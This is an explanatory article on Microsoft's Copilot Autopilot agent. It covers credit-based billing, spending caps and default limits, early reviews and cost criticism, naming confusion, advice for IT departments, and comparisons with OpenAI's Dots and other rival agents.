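In September, Office Watch found no price list showing how many credits Autopilot uses in a day of activity. No such list appears to have come out since, and no customer seems to have published an Autopilot bill.

The closest thing to a real cost comes from the Ignite keynote, where Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, showed how he had prepared a speech for a retail conference. Shelton recounts that Copilot researched the topics, outlined the talk, made a storyboard and a slide deck, built a customer tracker in Excel and coded a 3D demonstration. Althoff then set up an Autopilot to keep the material current. His usage tracker showed about 10,000 credits, or roughly $100, for two hours of his time.

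The figure covers the whole job, so Autopilot's share of it is unknown. The coding and research may have used most of the credits, and setting up the agent only a small part. The figure also can't include the weeks of updates the agent was supposed to do afterwards, whose cost would have been more useful to anyone budgeting for an Autopilot.

Shelton scales the $100 up to a company with 6,000 Copilot users. If one employee in ten did a job of that size every week, the credits would cost $3.12 million a year, compared with $2.16 million for the licences. The arithmetic is right, but the assumed usage is high, as few employees prepare the equivalent of a keynote speech with a 3D demonstration every week. The calculation is more useful as a warning that credits for a minority of heavy users can cost more than everyone's licences.

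Chris Regan, whose firm B&R Business Solutions sells and manages Microsoft products, told Millward that most of his customers stay within what their licences include. But some people he would never have expected to use agents heavily reach their quota a week into the month and keep asking for more. This suggests that job titles are a bad way to predict who will use the most credits. Regan was speaking in September about agents in general, so his experience doesn't show what an Autopilot costs.

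### How spending limits work

When administrators activate the default spending policy, they can set a monthly limit for the whole policy and another for each user. Both are optional. They also choose who receives alerts and at what level of spending. Further policies can give particular groups their own budgets, so a company could allow its sales team more credits than its warehouse staff. *Copilot Spending Policies* (Heil, 2026) reports that if a user falls under several policies, the highest personal limit applies, but advises testing this first.

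A hard cap stops spending, unlike an alert. Shelton reports that at Ignite, Microsoft demonstrated caps that halt its own agents. Administrators can also choose whether users who reach a limit see a warning, a way to request more credits, or nothing.

The last choice seems unwise for Autopilot. If the office manager's agent reached its cap on 20 January and stopped without a message, she might assume the cleaning firms had not replied and miss the notice deadline ten days later. Microsoft has not made clear whether an Autopilot that reaches its limit finishes its current task, keeps a list of what it missed, or tells its user that it has stopped.

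Users can see their own credit use, remaining credits and history in Copilot. Heil says the administrators' overview refreshes every four hours, and recommends a weekly review by service, group and agent during the first months. A weekly review should be enough to find a badly written goal that wastes a few dollars a day, but a company also needs a cap in case an agent gets stuck repeating an expensive task overnight.

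Other features may draw on the same allowance. ChangePilot reports that from December, people who have used up the amount in their licence can keep using certain AI models with credits. If an employer sets one limit for everything, somebody who does a lot of demanding work in Chat might therefore have fewer credits left for their Autopilot.

### The default limit for small businesses

Copilot Business is a version of the licence for organisations with up to 300 users. Plans that include it cost between $18 and $32 per user per month. Microsoft has begun to switch on usage-based billing by default for new purchases of these plans, with a limit of 4,000 credits, or about $40, per user per month.

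Normally, nobody can incur charges until an administrator creates a spending policy. With a new Copilot Business purchase, Microsoft creates both the policy and the Azure subscription. Heil notes that the policy then also covers any Copilot Business licences the organisation already had, although an existing spending policy stays in place. Microsoft does not set these up automatically for organisations that already hold the enterprise Copilot licence or Microsoft 365 E7.

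For purchases directly from Microsoft, the default has applied since 19 October. For purchases through partner firms, Microsoft moved the start date from 2 November to 1 December, and then to the first quarter of 2027. Articles from September and October therefore often give dates that are no longer correct.

#### Whether the limit covers Autopilot

Autopilot very probably uses usage-based billing. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1*, summarises a Microsoft FAQ that names Autopilot among the early-access products billed this way. Spending policies also have a setting that automatically adds new usage-billed services, and Asböck and buckleyPLANET both report that the setting is on by default.

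Microsoft's short descriptions of the change name Cowork and two developer tools but not Autopilot, so it is slightly unclear whether the policy covers Autopilot. An administrator can check the policy's list of services to find out. The default doesn't enrol anyone in Frontier, so for now buying new licences won't by itself start Autopilots in a small business.

#### What 100 users could cost

A company with 100 Copilot Business users could use up to 400,000 credits a month under the default, which is $4,000. This is a ceiling and not an expected bill, since Microsoft charges only for the credits that people use. The first three rows below are invented to show how far below the ceiling a bill could fall:

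| Use in one month | Credits | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses a paid feature | 0 | $0 |
| 20 people use 1,500 credits each | 30,000 | $300 |
| 50 people use 2,500 credits each | 125,000 | $1,250 |
| All 100 people reach the limit | 400,000 | $4,000 |

The licences would cost the same company between $1,800 and $3,200 a month, so usage charges at the ceiling would exceed the licence cost. According to Heil, some early briefings for partner firms mentioned a default of $10 per user, and a company of that size using this figure to budget would have expected a ceiling of $1,000.

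The limit applies to each person separately, so even if 99 out of 100 people used nothing, the other would still have to stop at 4,000 credits or ask for more. Althoff's task at Ignite would have used two and a half months of that allowance.

Microsoft's example of what 4,000 credits buy includes only Cowork tasks. In a month, one user could get four weekly rounds each of customer meeting preparation, inbox sorting and sales reviews, plus two responses to requests for proposals and a pitch deck. If "four weekly" means once a week, that is 15 jobs at an average of about 267 credits each. These jobs would leave no credits for an Autopilot, which is supposed to keep up with the inbox every day. Someone who uses both features regularly may well need a higher limit or have to choose which one to spend the credits on.

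A small business that wants no usage charges has to act before or soon after buying. Microsoft tells partner firms in its FAQ that a limit of zero turns off usage billing. But Heil mentions an administrator who found that the admin center rejected zero and required at least 2,000 credits per user. He suggests testing the setting, and keeping users out of spending policies if the company wants only what the licence includes. Customers who buy through a partner should also agree with that firm on who sets the limits, because the usage charges appear on the partner's invoice.

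Larger companies don't get the 4,000-credit default. Their administrators choose the limits when they set up billing, and can choose to have none. A first trial of Autopilot with a small group and a low cap on each person's credits would show how many credits an ordinary worker's agent uses in a month, which Microsoft hasn't published.

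## How reviewers and IT specialists received it

Microsoft began releasing Autopilot to Frontier customers on 17 November 2026. No independent reviewer appears to have published a hands-on test of it by early December. The people who wrote about it had read Microsoft's announcement, received a briefing or watched a stage demonstration. Most were judging the whole Copilot app rather than Autopilot alone.

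The lack of reviews has practical causes. To test an Autopilot, a journalist needs an employer that is in the Frontier program and has set up usage-based billing. She also needs a mailbox full of real work, because the agent would have no commitments to track in an empty test account. She then has to wait several weeks to find out whether it can manage a long project, and some of what she learns will be in her colleagues' emails, which she may not be free to publish. The closest thing to a hands-on report is A Guide to Cloud's account of Scout, which ran on the user's own computer.

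### The September launch coverage

Bishop's report for GeekWire and Rubino's Windows Central article, *The AI built for work* (2026), both came out at 5 a.m. Seattle time on 25 September. Giret's *Microsoft Introduces Unified Copilot Desktop App With Code and Autopilot Features* (2026) followed less than five minutes later. Bishop's article takes about seven minutes just to read, so Microsoft had probably briefed at least some of these writers in advance. A briefing gives journalists time to ask questions, but the company chooses what to show them.

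Rubino was the most favourable of the three. He called the new Copilot a "strategic reset" and a major shift in how Microsoft wants AI to work across Windows, and he welcomed a simpler, more capable assistant. His praise is for Microsoft's direction and has little bearing on whether an office worker should let a cloud agent draft her replies. Giret found the app less novel, writing that Microsoft was following a recent trend for AI "super apps" that combine chat, coding and agents.

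Udinmwen (2026) came closer to discussing Autopilot in *Microsoft just gave Copilot a serious upgrade*, for TechRadar. He wrote that Microsoft was turning Copilot from an assistant into a "persistent workplace agent" and making some surprisingly big bets. He applied "persistent" to Copilot as a whole, but the word describes Autopilot much better than it describes Chat, which stops after each answer.

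Daniel Sims wrote more directly in TechSpot's *Microsoft wants Copilot to become an "OS" that writes your documents* that Autopilot offers the highest level of automation in the new app, and that once it has a role and an objective, it schedules meetings, follows up with contacts and resumes projects without further human input. That goes further than Microsoft's demonstrations, in which the agent leaves a purchase order to its user and checks with her before submitting an expense report. Sims was writing two months before the November video, from an announcement that stressed how much the agent could do alone. Readers who know Autopilot only from the September coverage may expect it to need less supervision than it does.

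*Microsoft se retire de la course aux chatbots personnels*, a French article on the developer site Developpez.com, argued that Microsoft had given up on a consumer AI companion, leaving that business to OpenAI and others, to focus exclusively on companies. "Exclusively" is too strong, since individuals can still use the Copilot app, but it is accurate for Autopilot so far because only organisations can get one.

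### The case in its favour

Two specialists wrote longer assessments after the Ignite keynote on 17 November. Both based their opinions on the stage demonstrations, and neither described using an Autopilot.

rquickenden, writing the next morning, liked the fact that Autopilot works inside Outlook, Teams, meetings and files, so people don't have to keep bringing their work to the AI. This is a real advantage for the office manager with the cleaning contract. An agent from another company would need her permission, and probably her employer's, to connect to each of those systems. But easy access doesn't make an agent better at judging which email matters, and a company that keeps its files and chats outside Microsoft 365 would benefit less.

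His other main argument was that Microsoft designed Autopilot around company accounts, permissions and administration, whereas companies that adopt a powerful personal agent usually have to work out how to secure it afterwards. He expects Autopilot to fit well with corporate IT, especially in organisations that already use Microsoft's security products. He described the idea of giving an agent its own identity and supervising it like a human worker as a "huuuuuge culture and tech shift".

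Shelton was impressed by the system around the agent. The keynote seemed to him to present a system that large companies could already use to run and supervise their AI, rather than just a chat window attached to office software. He pointed out that the agents have the same identity and security controls as people, that the work stays in the organisation's own tenant, and that customers can choose between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. He thinks Microsoft wants to bring everything together in one place for AI, as Teams did for collaboration.

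Shelton had predicted in March that the winners in AI might be the companies that control the environment in which models run, even if other companies have better models. He wrote that the keynote made him think he was right, so he was not an entirely neutral viewer. If he is right, Autopilot could succeed without being the best agent, because a large company might prefer a slightly weaker one that its IT department can supervise. That company would then find it harder to leave Microsoft, because after two years its routines, access rules and agents' memories would all be in Microsoft's system, and a rival would have to be much better to justify moving them.

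### Doubts about trust

rquickenden also raised five questions about an always-on agent. He wanted to know which data it can reach, what it is able to alter, which actions a person must approve, what follows from a mistake, and who supervises it. He looked for Microsoft's answers in Autopilot's access controls and approval steps, and in the monitoring that Agent 365 provides. He also mentioned Microsoft Perception, a security system made up of several agents, which Microsoft made generally available at Ignite. Its purpose is to help defenders keep up with attackers who use AI.

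These products help most with supervision. They do less about mistakes, because a wrong price in an ordinary email to a supplier doesn't look like an attack.

In June, critics accused Microsoft of trying to make people dependent on AI through Scout. Okemwa (2026), in *Nadella claps back at claims Microsoft wants AI‑dependent users*, reported that the chief executive dismissed the accusation. Nadella's denial concerned Microsoft's intentions, but people can become dependent on a product without anyone intending it. An office manager who has left every deadline to her Autopilot for a year may find it hard to manage without one. Microsoft also charges for usage, so it earns more when agents do more of the work, although employers have an incentive to limit that use because they pay the bill.

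### Doubts about cost

Shelton's strongest criticism was about money. He turned Judson Althoff's $100 demonstration into a joke unit, the "Judson", which is one person, one Sunday and about $100 of AI. If all 6,000 employees of a company did one Judson a week, the company would pay $31.2 million a year. At one a month, it would pay $7.2 million, more than three times the cost of their Copilot licences. Shelton called the weekly figure extreme but defended the comparison, saying that most of what Althoff did was ordinary office work.

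Microsoft acknowledges that customers are worried about cost. Less than an hour after Althoff's demonstration, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, told the same audience that heads of IT and finance at other companies say their spending on tokens is "going through the roof". Tokens are the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure a model's work. At the prices of the most advanced models, Suleyman said, "the math just isn't sustainable".

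Suleyman's solution is for customers to use Microsoft's own cheaper models. Shelton replied that this lowers the price of a token but doesn't reduce the number of tokens used. He cited the research firm Gartner's forecast that the cost of running the AI for each agentic workflow will rise more than fivefold through 2028, even as tokens get cheaper. If the price of a token halved while the cost of a workflow rose fivefold, the workflow would be using ten times as many tokens. Gartner's forecast covers agents in general, but an Autopilot could easily follow this pattern, since it reads and checks things all day without being asked.

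Microsoft's other answer is its spending caps, and it made a similar argument about Cowork in June. According to Dawn's *Microsoft launches AI agent with pay-as-you-go pricing*, Cowork was off by default, companies could cap what each employee or team spent, and users could choose a less powerful model to save money. Customers had a recent reason to want such protection, because GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had moved to usage-based billing earlier that month and some developers were angry when their bills rose sharply.

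Spending caps ease fears of a surprise bill, but companies still have to decide whether the work is worth the price. Shelton doesn't advise them against using agents. He thinks some of the work agents do is plainly worth paying for, and called Althoff's Sunday a bargain.

### Copilot's earlier record

Autopilot also inherits Copilot's reputation. In August, IDM's *Copilot overhaul after weak global adoption* reported that leaked internal figures had set off the biggest restructuring of Microsoft's Copilot strategy in three years. The figures showed that very few of Microsoft's commercial customers paid for Copilot or used it regularly. Microsoft decided to merge the consumer and business versions, cut features it judged to have failed, and introduce always-on agents. Autopilot was therefore partly a response to weak demand for Copilot. People who ignored the assistant may not want an agent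 either, although some may have ignored it because they had to start every task themselves.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a report by The Information that in the summer of 2025 some customers found Copilot buggy and not good enough at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, who now runs Office and Copilot, proposed paying Anthropic for its models, an idea he says was "heresy" because Microsoft relied on OpenAI. Microsoft has since added Anthropic's models, so complaints from 2025 are poor evidence about the current software. But they help explain why an IT manager who remembers them might want a long trial before giving Copilot more freedom.

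The more general criticism is that Microsoft starts too many AI projects. In the June article *Microsoft is burning its Windows and Office safety blanket*, Okemwa (2026) complained that the company's AI rollout felt more like hype than innovation and left Windows and Office without a compelling story. Windows Central published that article and, three months later, Rubino's much warmer one. Microsoft had just abandoned Copilot+ PC, its brand for computers designed to run AI, when Sims wrote in TechSpot that it was unclear whether Home, Code and Autopilot would join a "growing trail of shelved AI initiatives".

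Cancelling Autopilot would hurt users more than dropping a laptop brand name would. Someone who had spent six months correcting the agent's habits would lose that work unless Microsoft provided a way to export it. Microsoft doesn't appear to have answered Sims's doubt directly, but quietly dropping Autopilot would be difficult because it is one of the three main sections of the Copilot app and Nadella named it to investors in July as part of the company's plans.

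Nadella responded to doubts about reliability. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint*, reports that Nadella apologised for the outage that hit Microsoft's services shortly before Ignite, saying, "I know we have work to do."

### The names

In September, rquickenden joked that Microsoft loves a new name, logo and story, but argued that the new Copilot was "far far more than a new brand". Microsoft officially calls the rebuilt app Copilot, a name it had already given to several products. Merging them left fewer apps to tell apart, which is Microsoft's main answer to complaints about confusing names. But the names of the app's sections still need explaining, since Home is for work and Code is for people who may never have written code.

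Specialists disagree on what to call the agent. In "Microsoft Copilot Autopilot", rquickenden struck out the word "Copilot". Doy (2026) later put it in brackets in another version of his title, *Are you excited about Microsoft Autopilot?* The inconsistency is a minor problem for people who follow Microsoft closely, but more of a nuisance for an employee who searches for help with Autopilot and finds instructions for setting up a Windows laptop.

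Nadella added to the confusion by calling Copilot "a new OS for work". An operating system, such as Windows, is the basic software that runs a computer, while Copilot is an application. The phrase reminded Sims of Project Aion, a reported Microsoft experiment with a separate operating system built around Copilot. Microsoft may have shelved that project, but Sims noticed that parts of the new Copilot demonstration closely resembled Aion.

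### What specialists advise companies to prepare

Most of the advice is about money. Shelton tells companies to decide who is responsible for the usage bill before the first one arrives. He also tells them to negotiate credit prices and spending caps together with the licences, because a customer has more bargaining power before it renews a large contract. He suggests asking Microsoft whether credits are pooled across the tenant, whether customers can prepay at a better rate, and which reports show each user's and agent's consumption early enough to act on it.

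Pooling could matter when some people use far more credits than others. Suppose a company with 100 Copilot users prepays for 1,000 credits each, or 100,000 in total. Twenty people need 4,000 credits each and the rest need none. If the credits are pooled, the prepaid total covers the 80,000 needed. If they aren't, the twenty heavy users each run out after 1,000 credits, while their colleagues' 80,000 go unused.

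Directions on Microsoft, the analyst firm Shelton writes for, published a report on 13 November about the many units other than Copilot Credits that Microsoft uses to meter its AI services. A finance department that budgets only for credits could therefore miss some of the cost of a larger project involving agents.

Doy also seems to favour setting up cost controls first. In October he published two articles on controlling Copilot costs, one of them a guide to setting up the tools. He wrote about preparing for Autopilot on 1 November, more than two weeks before the Frontier release. That order makes sense for companies too, because an agent can start spending money on its first day.

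rquickenden's five questions also make a useful checklist. Before admitting its first users, a company could write a one-line answer to each. For the question about mistakes, the answer might be that the user tells the people affected within a day and the IT department pauses the agent if it happens twice. A department that can't agree on an answer probably isn't ready for an Autopilot.

Several of these writers work in a business that benefits when customers need help. Shelton, a contract adviser, gains if companies find Microsoft's pricing complicated. rquickenden's September article presented the new Copilot as an opportunity for managed services (running a customer's IT for a fee), AI governance and cost management. Millward writes for CRN, whose readers include firms that sell and manage Microsoft products. The advice may still be right, and Shelton's warning about costs could well slow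 other firms' sales. Customers can also do much of the preparation without a consultant. For example, once billing is in place, an administrator can set a low spending cap in a few minutes.

### Comparisons with rival agents

Nobody appears to have tested Autopilot side by side with another company's agent. Bishop presented the new app as a challenge to OpenAI and Anthropic. rquickenden briefly compared Autopilot with Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, because the user gives the agent a name and a goal, and it keeps working without further prompts.

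Dots have become much easier to get since he wrote that. OpenAI opened them on 2 December to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, December 2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects.

| | Autopilot | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Employees of organisations that use Microsoft 365 | Individual subscribers |
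| Who decides what it can reach | The employer and the user | The user, by connecting accounts |
| Price | $30 a month for the licence, plus 1 cent per credit | Available from $20 a month |
| Availability in early December 2026 | Early-access customers | Paying subscribers |

Dots look cheaper, but the prices are hard to compare without knowing how much work OpenAI allows for the $20. The same $20 buys 2,000 Copilot Credits, enough for six or seven light tasks if each uses the most credits Microsoft estimates. For most office workers, the choice will depend more on their employer than on price. Someone can start using a Dot at home right away, but connecting it to their work email may break company rules. An Autopilot comes with the employer's approval, but workers have to wait for it.

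The same division applies to Muse, Meta's personal agent. Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, October 2026). Microsoft has not published the number of Autopilots. A low number would be weak evidence of what office workers think of Autopilot, since most of them can't have one yet.

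Anthropic both competes with Microsoft and supplies it. Cowork ran on Anthropic's models when Microsoft made it generally available in June, according to Dawn. If an Autopilot also uses one of these models, comparing it with Anthropic's own agents would partly test the same model with different tools, company data and approval rules. Anthropic also announced in June that it would charge even premium subscribers by use for its newest models, so companies that leave Microsoft to avoid usage charges may still face them.

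rquickenden's longest comparison was with OpenClaw. He thinks it suits developers, enthusiasts and organisations that want to run the software themselves and choose among many models, while Autopilot suits companies already committed to Microsoft 365. The gap may narrow, because developers are working on OpenClaw Enterprise, an open-source system for governing and auditing such agents. In mid-November it was still an early version, intended only for companies' internal pilots.
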